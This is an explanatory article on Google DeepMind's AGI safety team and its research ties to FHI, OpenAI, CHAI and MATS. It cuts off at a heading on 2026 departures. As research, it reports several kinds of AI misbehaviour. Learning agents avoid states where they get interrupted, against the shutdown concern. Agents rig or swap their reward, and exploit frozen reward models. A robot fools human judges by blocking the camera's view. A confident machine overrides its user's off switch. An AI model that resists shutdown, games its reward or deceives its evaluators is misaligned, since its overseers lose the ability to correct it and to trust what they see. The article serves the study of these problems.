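# Google DeepMind's AGI safety team and its ties to FHI, OpenAI, CHAI, the UK AI Security Institute and MATS

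## The team, its outside partners, and the 2016 paper with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute

Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team is the main group at Google's AI laboratory working on technical ways to keep AI from causing an existential catastrophe, one that ends or permanently cripples human civilisation. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) says the team's work includes shaping how Google's Gemini models behave, studying their internals, monitoring the reasoning they write out before answering, and assessing new models for severe risks.

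DeepMind has had an AGI safety team since 2016. The present one grew out of two earlier groups, Alignment and Scalable Alignment, and had its current name by August 2024. It grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the first part of 2024, when it roughly estimated its size at 30 to 50 people, depending on who was counted. Anca Dragan, Rohin Shah, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr led it then, with DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg as executive sponsor. More recently, Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, name only Shah as the team's leader. Shah and Dragan were still writing together for the company in September 2026, in an essay for the DeepMind Institute, its new publishing platform. That month Josh Engels, who had just left the team, publicly warned that AI could do "immense harm" within five years, according to Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning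 on AI causing ‘immense harm’* (2026).

Five outside bodies recur in the team's history:

- The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research centre at the University of Oxford that studied large questions about humanity's future.
- OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is a rival laboratory whose researchers ran a joint experiment with DeepMind's in 2017.
- The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) is a group at the University of California, Berkeley, that the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded.
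- The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the British government's body for research on advanced AI. It opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025.
- MATS is a training programme in which early-career researchers carry out a project under an established mentor.

Some of these ties are joint papers, and others involve hiring or mentoring. AISI also has a formal agreement with the company as a whole.

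The link with FHI is the oldest. According to Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), Demis Hassabis spoke at the institute's first conference on AI in January 2011, soon after DeepMind was founded. FHI hired Stuart Armstrong as a technical AI safety researcher that same year. In 2016, Armstrong and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind wrote a paper about switching off AI systems.

### Safely interruptible agents

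The paper is about reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error. At each step the agent takes an action, observes what happens and receives a number, the reward. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy. A policy's value is the total reward it is expected to collect over time, with each reward multiplied by a fixed factor γ below 1 (the discount) for every step of delay. The agent's goal is to find the policy with the highest value.

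*Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, begins with the example of a warehouse robot. The robot can stay inside and sort boxes for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry boxes in for a reward of 1, because carrying matters more. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside when it rains, someone has to shut it down and bring it in, and it gets no reward. Going outside therefore earns an average of 0.5, which is less than sorting, so the robot learns to stay inside. The designers scored the two jobs correctly, but the shutdowns changed the task.

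Discarding the interrupted episodes does not solve the problem, since that is likely to skew the training data in some other way. Armstrong had earlier proposed giving the agent a compensating reward for each interruption. The 2016 paper instead treats an interruption as a temporary change of policy, in which another rule chooses the agent's actions while the environment and the reward function stay the same.

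Write π for the agent's own policy and σ for the interruption policy, which might be "step back from the cliff" or "stop moving". After a history h of actions and observations, a function I(h) between 0 and 1 gives the strength of the case for interrupting, and θₜ caps the probability that an interruption takes effect at time t. The agent then chooses action a with probability

π′(a | h) = θₜ I(h) · σ(a | h) + (1 − θₜ I(h)) · π(a | h).

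I and θ are parts of the agent. They determine how likely it is to obey once someone has pressed the button, not how often people press it. The cap, θ, is needed because an agent that people always stop at the same spot never learns what lies beyond it. θ must rise towards 1 so that, in the long run, the button works whenever it should.

Safe interruptibility is a condition on what such an agent has learned. Take the history h′ₜ that it has lived through up to time t, interruptions included. From that point compare two continuations, both free of interruptions: one under the best possible policy π*, the other under the agent's own policy π. Then π is safely interruptible if, for every choice of I and σ, there is some schedule of caps rising to 1 for which, with probability 1,

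V(π* | h′ₜ) − V(π | h′ₜ) → 0 as t → ∞,

where V is the value from that point on. (A weaker version requires only that the average of the gap over time goes to zero.) In other words, however often people have interrupted the agent, it ends up acting as if nobody ever would again.

A two-state example with a discount of 0.5 shows how an agent can fail this test. In the first state, action *b* gives a reward of 0.9 and leaves the agent where it is, while action *a* gives 1 and leads to the second state. There, *a* gives 1 again, but an interruption forces the agent to take *b*, which gives 0. Without interruptions, the best policy is always to take *a*, with a value of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, while always taking *b* in the first state has a value of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. If the probability of interruption is at least 0.5, the second step of the best policy gives at most 0.5 on average. Even if every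 later step gave the full reward, the policy's value would be at most 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.75. An agent that accounts for interruptions when maximising reward will therefore always take *b*. It never enters the second state, so nobody interrupts it again, and its value stays 0.2 below that of the best policy at every step.

Whether a real learning algorithm falls into this trap depends on one term in its update rule. Many agents keep a table Q(s, a), an estimate of the value of taking action a in state s. After a step that earns reward r and leads to state s′, the agent moves its old estimate some way towards a target:

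| Method | Target for Q(s, a) | Which next action a′ |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) | the best one in the table |
| Sarsa | r + γ · Q(s′, a′) | the one the agent really takes |
| Safe Sarsa | r + γ · Q(s′, a′) | a fresh draw from the agent's own policy |

Suppose the agent has just moved from the first state to the second, and an interruption forces it to take action b. Under Q-learning, this doesn't change the estimate for the move, because the target uses the best available action, which is still a. Under Sarsa, the target uses the forced action, so as interruptions become nearly certain, the estimate for entering the second state falls and the agent learns to avoid that state. Orseau and Armstrong fix this by drawing the action in the target, a′, from the agent's own policy, regardless of what the agent was forced to do. The estimates then converge to the same values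 as they would without interruptions.

These proofs require a finite world in which the agent can get from any state to any other and keeps exploring. Under one schedule that works, the agent tries a random action with probability c/√n on its nth visit to a state, and the probability of interruption is capped at 1 − c′/√n, where c and c′ are constants. The chance of an uninterrupted random try then shrinks like 1/n. Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, the agent still tries every action infinitely often.

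Orseau and Armstrong also wanted to address a concern raised by Stephen Omohundro and FHI's founder, Nick Bostrom, that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown because it would lose reward. They took an idealised agent that learns to act optimally in any deterministic world a computer could simulate, changed its exploration slightly, and proved that it meets the weaker version of the condition. The agent is uncomputable, so no one could build it. It is a counterexample to the claim that any sufficiently clever reward-maximiser must resist shutdown, but the result proves little about the systems people build.

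"Safely Interruptible Agents" leaves open whether every algorithm can easily be made safely interruptible, and gives policy-search methods, which adjust a policy directly, as a doubtful case. The theory also doesn't cover interruptions that an agent can predict, such as a shutdown at 2 a.m. every day. Ideally, the agent would accept such a shutdown and also leave its work in good order beforehand, which may require quite different methods.

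The paper's abstract describes an operator pressing "the big red button", but the phrase is a misleading summary of the result. The guarantee concerns bias in learning. An agent with a badly chosen reward function would meet the definition and still go back to pursuing the wrong goal after each interruption. It would have no motive to disable the button or to protect it, so it might destroy the button as a side effect of something else. Researchers at CHAI later looked for a way to give an agent a positive reason to leave its off switch alone. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organisation where Armstrong was also an associate, made a more modest claim in its June 2016 announcement, which described interruptibility as an attempt to formalise one piece of corrigibility, the broader property of an agent that helps its operators to correct or replace it.

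The uses the Future of Humanity Institute gave when it announced the paper were also more modest. For example, engineers training a Mars rover on Earth will stop it and carry it back whenever it strays, but they do not want it to rely on that help on Mars. Orseau said there was "no doubt FHI and Google DeepMind will work again together".

### Agents that can influence their own reward

The 2016 paper assumes that the reward function, the rule that scores the agent's behaviour, is correct from the start. Designers often cannot write down such a rule, so they have the agent learn it from people. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020), by Armstrong, Leike, Orseau and Legg, examines what goes wrong when an agent learns its reward function while pursuing it. In their analysis, the agent can gain by influencing the feedback people give it. DeepMind was among the paper's funders.

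Armstrong and colleagues' running example is a child who asks a parent which career to follow. The parent's answer becomes the child's reward function. Being a banker is the easier goal and yields a reward of 10, while being a doctor yields 1. If the child knows that the mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor", the child will ask the mother and collect 10. The child has learned nothing, because choosing whom to ask amounted to choosing the goal. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process riggable.

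Their first safety condition, unriggability, rules this out. Let e(h) be the probability-weighted average of the reward functions the agent might hold after a complete history h. The process is unriggable if, from any point onwards, the expected value of e(h) is the same whatever policy the agent follows. The agent can still learn, but it cannot push the result in a chosen direction on average.

A process can be unriggable and still give an agent a reason to change its reward. For example, suppose an agent is about to play chess. A coin toss will decide whether it plays white or black, and its reward is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can choose to be rewarded for the other side winning instead. Whether or not it makes this swap, the chance that its reward will be for white to win is one half, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so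 the agent will make the swap.

The second condition, uninfluenceability, closes that gap. It requires the right reward function to be a fact about the world, for which the agent's history is only evidence. In symbols, with μ standing for a possible world and R for a reward function,

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h), summed over all μ.

The agent's actions can change what it knows about μ but not which R goes with μ. The child's case meets this condition if the parents are sure to agree, since asking either of them then reveals the same fact. If the two answers are independent coin tosses, the process is unriggable but fails the condition, because the child's choice of whom to ask settles the career whenever the parents disagree. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. An unriggable process need not be uninfluenceable, but if the set of possible worlds is large enough, one can construct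 an uninfluenceable process with the same expected rewards.

Riggable processes can lead to behaviour that is bad by every standard the agent might adopt. If asking the mother carries a penalty of 1, whichever career results, the child still asks her, because her answer leads to a reward of 10 − 1 = 9 and the father's leads to only 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that for any riggable process, some relabelling of its reward functions produces an agent that gives up reward with certainty on all of them.

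They also ran the example as a small simulation on a grid of twelve squares, with money in one square, a stethoscope in another, and a penalty of 0.1 per move. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the agent avoided asking them. Until it asked, it counted the two careers as equally likely to be right, so it valued walking directly to the money at half of 10, minus the 0.1 penalty, or 4.9. Asking would have fixed its goal as the stethoscope, worth 1. By the correct standard, going for the money scored −0.1. An agent with their remedy went straight for the stethoscope and scored 0.9.

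The remedy is a counterfactual reward: the designers pick a default policy in advance, here "go and ask the mother", and define the correct reward as the one the agent would have learned by following it. In the paper's example, an agent told to maximise whatever reward someone will have written in an envelope an hour from now can write its own. If the instruction instead refers to what would have been in the envelope had nobody switched the agent on, the agent gains nothing by tampering.

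This works in a toy world where the agent can compute what would have happened. Outside such a world, someone has to define "asking" and "parent" precisely enough for a machine, a problem the paper leaves open. The paper also acknowledges that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the safer kinds require designers to settle a lot in advance. Yet the main appeal of keeping a human in the loop, as DeepMind and OpenAI researchers had done in 2017, is that people can correct a mistaken reward as the mistakes appear.

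### Other links, and the end of FHI

The second of the 2020 conditions can be shown in a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The learning process is sound if no path leads from the agent's policy to its reward function. Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter had used similar diagrams in 2019, and Everitt, at DeepMind, and Ryan Carey, at FHI, later wrote together about the incentives that such diagrams reveal. The safety team still has a line of work called causal alignment. Shah and Farquhar report that this work produced a proof that any generally competent agent must have learned a model of its world, and that an observer can recover this model from the agent's behaviour. The team's researchers in this area are also developing ways to measure how far language models pursue goals.

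Allan Dafoe, who by 2024 was one of the four leaders of DeepMind's team, wrote a 2018 research agenda on AI governance that FHI lists among its key papers.

Armstrong left FHI in 2022 to co-found a company, Aligned AI. The institute was already in decline. According to its closing statement, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, to which it belonged, stopped it from raising money or hiring from 2020, and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The statement attributes this to "administrative headwinds" and doesn't explain the faculty's reasons further. FHI closed on 16 April 2024. According to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a single page with four paragraphs of text replaced its website that day.

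## The 2017 experiment with OpenAI on learning from human preferences

In June 2017, DeepMind's safety team and OpenAI published a way to train an agent without writing a reward function by hand. A person compares short clips of the agent's behaviour, and the agent learns its goal from the person's choices. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. Most people can recognise a well-scrambled egg, but it isn't clear how to express that goal in terms of the robot's sensors, and a rough approximation often rewards behaviour that nobody wanted.

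Paul Christiano had written about learning from human preferences since 2015 and joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. He considered using simulated feedback, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to start with real people. Jan Leike worked on prototypes at DeepMind, which he had joined after a doctorate under Marcus Hutter and six months at FHI. In *Learning through human feedback*, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) justified working with a rival by arguing that safety research must be open and collaborative for good practices to spread. A day later, OpenAI announced in *Learning from human preferences* (2017) that the two organisations planned to keep collaborating on long-term safety. Neither announcement explains who approached whom.

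Of the paper's six authors, Christiano and Amodei were at OpenAI, and Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg were at DeepMind. The sixth, Tom Brown, worked on it at OpenAI, but the conference version lists him at Google Brain, then a separate AI group within Google. Laurent Orseau, Armstrong's co-author on the 2016 paper on interruptions, read a draft.

### How the method works

The method runs three processes side by side:

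1. The agent acts in its environment and adjusts its policy by ordinary reinforcement learning. Its rewards come from a neural network, the reward model, which predicts how good each step is.
2. The system picks pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person chooses the better clip, declares a tie or answers "can't tell", in which case the system drops the pair.
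3. The system adjusts the reward model to fit the person's choices so far.

As the reward model changes, so does the agent's behaviour, and the person then judges clips of the new behaviour.

Fitting the model requires a rule that connects rewards to choices. Let R₁ and R₂ be the total rewards that the model predicts for the two clips. The probability that the person prefers the first is then

P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

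For clips with predicted rewards of 2 and 1, this gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) = 0.73. Only the difference matters, so rewards of 12 and 11 would give the same answer. In chess, the gap between two players' Elo ratings likewise gives the odds of a win.

People sometimes press the wrong key, even when one clip is far better. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time. Half of those random answers favour the first clip, so the probability in the example becomes 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.05 = 0.71.

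Training reduces a penalty of −ln P, where P is the probability the model gave to the person's choice. In the example, the penalty is 0.35 if the person picks the first clip and 1.23 if they pick the second. Because of the 10% assumption, P never falls below 0.05, so the penalty for one mistaken choice is at most about 3.

The researchers asked people to compare pairs of clips because people did this more consistently than they scored single clips with a number. They trained three reward models on different random samples of the answers and averaged their predictions. They asked people about the pairs on which the three models disagreed most, although on some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random.

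### Results on robots and games

Most of the judges were contractors, who received a one- or two-sentence description of each task. They spent three to five seconds on an average pair and between 30 minutes and five hours on each task. For comparison, the researchers also trained agents on the true reward and on synthetic answers that a program computed from the true reward.

On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward, though their training was less stable. With 1,400 synthetic answers, agents did slightly better than with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it was higher for behaviour that usually leads to success. Human answers were typically between half as useful and just as useful as synthetic ones.

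The seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human comparisons each. In BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 synthetic answers were enough to match or nearly match training on the true score. Agents learned more slowly in Seaquest and Q\*bert, and never caught up in Space Invaders or Breakout. Human answers generally worked as well as synthetic ones or slightly worse, but in Q\*bert the agent trained on them never got past the first level. In Enduro, a driving game, human answers worked better than the true score. An agent exploring at random rarely overtakes another car, so it learned little from the true score, while the human judges rewarded any progress towards overtaking.

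These comparisons are rough because each result with human judges comes from a single training run. One of the authors did the judging on two of the robot tasks.

The best-known result is a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot. Training it took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time, while the agent accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. OpenAI's researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for the same trick, but the resulting flip was less elegant. The authors supplied the feedback themselves, and their evidence of success is a video, since there was no true reward to measure the backflip against.

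### Learning to look successful

The reward model is reliable only for behaviour like that in the clips people have judged. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, some Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. Comparisons collected during training can correct such errors, because a person sees the odd behaviour and rates it lower.

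Human judgments don't correct the reward model when the person is fooled as well. OpenAI reported that a robot meant to grasp an object instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. Each approving answer trained the reward model to reward this behaviour. The researchers fixed this case by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

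That remedy depended on someone noticing the trick, which becomes harder as AI systems take on work that people can't easily check. The DeepMind team's research on amplified oversight addresses this problem. *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024) describes its aim as supervision close to what a person would give if they fully understood why the system produced its output.

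### The 2018 follow-up

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, added recordings of an expert playing. The agent first imitated the expert and then improved through comparisons. In one version, the system automatically generated extra comparisons by ranking the expert's clips above the agent's early ones. Four of the authors were at DeepMind, and the other two, Amodei and Geoffrey Irving, were at OpenAI. Irving later moved to DeepMind.

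The table shows average scores for that version, trained with 6,800 synthetic answers per game, and for a similar agent trained on the true score.

| Game | Expert | Learned reward | True score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
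| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

Agents trained on the learned reward outscored those in the last column in only two games, Pong and Private Eye. But the agents in the last column received the score at every step, while the comparisons covered less than 1% of the other agents' experience. Ibarz and colleagues count the learned-reward agents' performance in Pong and Enduro as superhuman. These agents also beat the expert's average in Breakout, but their results there varied widely between runs.

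Demonstrations mattered most in games where rewards are hard to find by chance. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents made no progress from comparisons alone. In three games, agents also did worse with feedback from people than with feedback from the program. In Montezuma's Revenge, for instance, the human judge marked down clips in which the character died, although the game's score does not penalise death, and the agent became passive.

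The researchers also tested what happens when the comparisons stop, by freezing reward models from successful runs and training new agents on them. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose while the real score collapsed, because the agents had found loopholes in the reward model. Such lasting exploitation appeared only with frozen models.

### From games to chatbots

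The method is now usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. To train a chatbot, people compare two written answers to the same prompt instead of two clips. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to produce answers that score well.

OpenAI did much of the early work on this. Christiano tried the method on a small language model in mid-2017, but the results weren't promising. Irving started a larger team in 2018, which finished its first such project in 2019. Christiano took over when Irving left, and some of the team later applied the method to OpenAI's products. That led to InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions, and then to ChatGPT in November 2022.

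In 2026, developers still use human comparisons to train chatbots, along with judgements by other AI models and, for mathematics and code, automatic checks of whether an answer is correct.

### Did the work speed up AI?

Some people who worry about AI risk think this line of safety research did harm by making AI more profitable. Christiano defended it in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), and a critic he calls Oliver set out the objection in the comments. ChatGPT had reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months of its release. Oliver thought ChatGPT's effect on competition and investment was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra spending on AI capabilities, and credited most of its success to RLHF. He also didn't think others would soon have done the same work, because Anthropic was the only other laboratory with such a system and many of its staff had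 come from OpenAI.

Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and because the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought training on well-written example dialogues would have had a very similar effect. He also expected other developers to adopt RLHF sooner or later.

The two sides came closer to agreeing on the numbers. Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have added $10 billion to total AI spending of $200–500 billion, and guessed that without its release, powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later. He estimated that his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had sped up its arrival by a few days. The critic thought each extra dollar would hasten powerful AI three to five times as much as an average dollar spent on the technology.

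Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether training on example dialogues could have produced an equally good chatbot. The evidence in the thread is weak. Christiano pointed to two OpenAI models, one trained with RLHF and one without, and called the difference real but modest. The models may have differed in other ways. A later commenter cited Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot as proof that a product without RLHF would fail, but was guessing about how Microsoft had trained it.

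Christiano argues that the work was beneficial because researchers need to build the simple method before they can study its failures or improve on it. Debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge, also relies on learning from human judgements. One commenter objected that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, the safety benefits would also have come without this work. Christiano replied that doing something sooner, and in a different way, still matters. That is fair, but the same reasoning applies to the work's harms.

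### What remained of the tie

Leike, an author of both joint papers, moved to OpenAI and took over Christiano's team when Christiano left at the start of 2021. In 2023 he began co-leading OpenAI's Superalignment project. He explained in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) that the plan was to build an AI system about as capable as a human alignment researcher, then have it work out how to align systems far more capable than people.

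In May 2024 he joined Anthropic, which Amodei now runs. His team there has worked on aligning an automated researcher and on supervising AI systems whose work people struggle to judge. By September 2026 his colleague Evan Hubinger had the title of alignment science lead, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026).

Shah and colleagues report that DeepMind's team has since contributed environments to OpenAI's public suite of dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model has abilities that could enable severe harm. Environments are the simulated settings in which a model attempts a task. Shah and colleagues mention the contribution in a single clause and don't describe the environments.

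The same report's list of the team's outside collaborations includes no research paper written with OpenAI. The 2018 Atari study appears to be the last by the two laboratories alone, though a later one may exist. In 2025, researchers from both laboratories and many other organisations co-wrote a paper on monitoring models' chains of thought.

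## Researchers from Berkeley's CHAI and scholars trained through MATS

Rohin Shah, who leads DeepMind's safety team, came from Berkeley's CHAI, as did Anca Dragan, who ran the wider organisation above the team in 2024. Members of the team also mentor MATS scholars and sometimes hire those they have trained.

### From Berkeley to DeepMind

Shah started his doctorate in 2014 and joined CHAI only in his fourth year, after becoming convinced that building safe AI was important, according to CHAI's *Rohin Shah*. He describes his work there as building AI systems that learn to assist a person without knowing at first what that person wants. He finished his doctorate in 2020 and joined DeepMind's safety team as a research scientist. He was head of the team when the podcast host Rob Wiblin interviewed him in December 2025.

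His dissertation starts from the observation that people have already arranged the world to suit themselves. A machine should therefore be able to infer some of their preferences by looking around, as CHAI's *Rohin Shah Publishes Dissertation* (2021) explains. For example, a robot that finds an unbroken vase in the middle of a busy room can conclude that people have been taking care to walk around it, so nobody has to tell the robot to leave it alone. Dragan co-authored the 2019 paper that developed this idea.

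Dragan joined Berkeley's faculty in 2015, after a doctorate in robotics. In an undated Future of Life Institute profile, *Anca Dragan*, she doubts that current progress will lead to general AI soon but argues that even narrow systems can have catastrophic side effects. By 2024 she headed AI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind while remaining an associate professor at Berkeley. Shah and colleagues list two other groups in her organisation that year, one doing safety training for Gemini and the other working on aligning AI with people who hold different values. Pichai and Hassabis announced new roles for Hassabis and another DeepMind leader, Koray Kavukcuoglu, in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, a month before Dragan's September 2026 essay with Shah.

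A third member of the team, Alex Turner, had interned at CHAI for several summers and then worked there as a postdoctoral researcher, according to Turner's *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026).

### A machine that is unsure what people want

CHAI's founder, Stuart Russell, argues that designers should build machines to satisfy people's preferences instead of giving them a fixed goal. A machine should start out uncertain what those preferences are and treat what people do as evidence about them. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Dragan turned this into a mathematical model, now usually called an assistance game. In the model, a person and a machine receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it, so the machine does well by watching, asking and accepting correction.

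The same four researchers then applied the idea to shutdown in *The Off-Switch Game*. Suppose a machine is considering an action that is worth +1 to its user with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. It has three options:

- It can act at once, which is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and let the user decide whether to switch it off. A user who knows the action's true worth will allow it in the good case and stop it in the bad one, so this is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

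The machine therefore does best by letting the user control the switch. Safe interruptibility, by contrast, only keeps interruptions from biasing what an agent learns.

The result depends on the user's judgement. Suppose the user makes the wrong choice with probability ε, and the machine believes the action is good with probability p. Acting is then worth 2p − 1, while deferring is worth

p(1 − ε) − (1 − p)ε = p − ε.

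Deferring beats acting only when ε is smaller than 1 − p, meaning the user is less likely to be wrong than the machine. At p = 0.6, the machine defers to anyone who errs less than 40% of the time, but at p = 0.99 it overrides a user who errs 2% of the time. Delay can also make deferring worse than acting. In the original example, this happens once waiting for an answer lowers the payoff by more than 0.4.

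The machine's reason to defer thus shrinks as it learns. This is harmless if its confidence is justified. But if its designers left the user's real preferences out of the possibilities it considers, more evidence may only make it surer of a wrong answer. Ryan Carey, later of FHI, made this objection in 2017, showing that errors in the machine's model of people or rewards can remove its reason to obey.

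In their account of the team's recent work, Shah and Farquhar write that the team used to favour conceptual approaches that might scale to superhuman AI, and now puts more effort into methods that Google can use in current Gemini models. They don't mention assistance games or the off-switch game. The team's plans for AI control rely on monitoring and restricting a system that may have bad aims, and do not require the system to want correction.

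The problem of the mistaken user remains. In one of the team's studies, people checked facts in AI answers with help from another AI. The evidence this assistant gathered helped a lot, but also showing people its reasoning and confidence could make them trust it too much and lower their accuracy. In terms of the off-switch game, a machine can raise ε by explaining its own proposal.

### Two joint projects

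In 2020 Adam Gleave and Michael Dennis of CHAI worked with Russell, Shane Legg and Jan Leike on a way to compare reward functions without training an agent on each. Two different reward functions can favour the same behaviour. For example, one might double every reward in the other, or add a bonus for approaching a goal and take it back when the agent retreats. Their method, EPIC, removes bonuses of this kind, then measures the correlation ρ between the two functions over a sample of possible steps and converts it to a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). Equivalent functions are at distance 0 and opposite ones at distance 1. The researchers proved that a small distance limits how much an agent can lose by optimising one function when the other is correct. However, the distance depends on which steps are sampled.

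The BASALT benchmark, which Shah, Russell, Dragan and others launched as a competition in 2021, tests agents on tasks for which nobody has a reward function. The agents play the video game Minecraft, where they must find a cave, make a waterfall, build an animal pen or add a house to a village in the local style. Human judges watch recordings of two agents and choose the better one. In the 2017 Atari experiments, by contrast, researchers could always check an agent against the game's score. Shah and colleagues list BASALT among the team's outside collaborations.

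### How MATS works

MATS began in late 2021. Researchers apply to work with particular mentors, who set their own tests and choose their own scholars. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team's work on language model interpretability, the study of what happens inside these models, has asked applicants to spend roughly 10 to 20 hours on a small research problem of their choice. Successful applicants work full-time for about three months, usually in Berkeley or London. They meet their mentor regularly, get help from a research manager employed by MATS, and can apply for an extension to finish the project. MATS pays for their stipends, housing and computing, mainly from philanthropic donations, so scholars who work under DeepMind staff are not employed by DeepMind.

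In 2024 Shah and colleagues named seven mentors from the team: Arthur Conmy, Scott Emmons, Sebastian Farquhar, Victoria Krakovna, David Lindner, Nanda and Turner. MATS's profile *Joshua Engels (Josh)* lists Engels as another mentor, working on interpretability and on controlling and monitoring AI systems. The profile still lists him at DeepMind, although he and Turner left in 2026.

Nanda's scholars had produced more than ten papers by 2024. In the two years to July 2026, the team's members advised on over 70 pieces of work outside the company, including some by people who never took part in MATS.

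### Explaining one part of GPT-2

One of the papers from Nanda's stream is *Copy Suppression* (2023), by Callum McDougall, Conmy, Cody Rushing, Tom McGrath and Nanda. It examines one of the 144 attention heads in the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. An attention head carries information from earlier words in a text to the point where the model is predicting the next one. Earlier researchers had noticed a few heads that seemed to push the model away from the right answer, but nobody had a general explanation.

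McDougall and colleagues found that one such head corrects a common mistake. Earlier parts of the model tend to copy words that have already appeared, so after "All's fair in love and" they raise the probability of "love" as the next word. The head detects that the model is about to predict "love", attends to the earlier "love", and lowers the word's probability, which leaves more probability for "war".

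The researchers first looked for this mechanism in the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training. For about 85% of the tokens (words or parts of words) in GPT-2's vocabulary, attending to a token made it one of the ten that the head suppressed most.

They then tested how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression explained on ordinary web text. In one version of the model, they replaced the head's output with its average, which removed whatever it contributed in a particular context. In another, they kept only the head's copy suppression. The second version's predictions differed from the original model's by only 23.1% as much as the first version's did, so by this measure copy suppression accounts for 76.9% of what the head does.

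The finding also affects how researchers study other components. They often measure a component's importance by removing it and seeing how much the output changes. But if they remove a head that copies "love", the suppressing head has less to suppress, so the output changes less than expected and the copying head looks less important than it was. On one narrow task, copy suppression explained 39% of this effect, which is called self-repair.

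This is an unusually complete account of one component, but the model has 143 other heads and is tiny by current standards.

### Testing a popular tool

By 2024 the team's interpretability work focused on sparse autoencoders, networks that translate a model's internal activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature stands for a concept a person can recognise.

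In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, advised by Nanda among others, tested whether this translation was useful. Kantamneni and Engels had begun the project as a two-week research sprint in Nanda's MATS stream. The test used probing, which means training a simple classifier on a model's internal activity to detect some property of the text the model is reading. They used 113 datasets and made the task harder by providing few examples, making one class much rarer than the other, adding wrong labels, or testing on data unlike the training data. If the features matched concepts, they should have helped most in these conditions.

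Probes built on autoencoder features sometimes did best on a single dataset, but that is a weak test, because with enough methods and datasets one of them will do so by chance. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore compared a toolkit of ordinary probes with one that also included the autoencoder probes. For each dataset, they picked the probe from each toolkit that did best on held-out examples. Adding the autoencoder probes brought no consistent improvement.

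The team reached a similar conclusion. Shah and Farquhar report that its attempts to apply sparse autoencoders to practical tasks had mostly negative results. The team then moved most of its effort to other topics, including ordinary probes, which now help Google detect misuse of Gemini.

### From scholar to employee

McDougall and Engels later joined DeepMind. In December 2025, Nanda's group explained its change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, whose authors included McDougall, Engels, Conmy and another colleague, Bilal Chughtai.

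For the team, MATS works partly as a long job trial, since a mentor sees months of someone's research before any decision to hire. In 2023, Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, summarised the complaints against programmes like MATS, including that they train more people than the field has jobs for and that some of those people end up making AI more capable. Kidd accepted that these were real concerns and pointed to how selective MATS is. His reply addresses the first complaint better than the second, because AI companies compete for the strongest candidates.

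### Three departures in 2026

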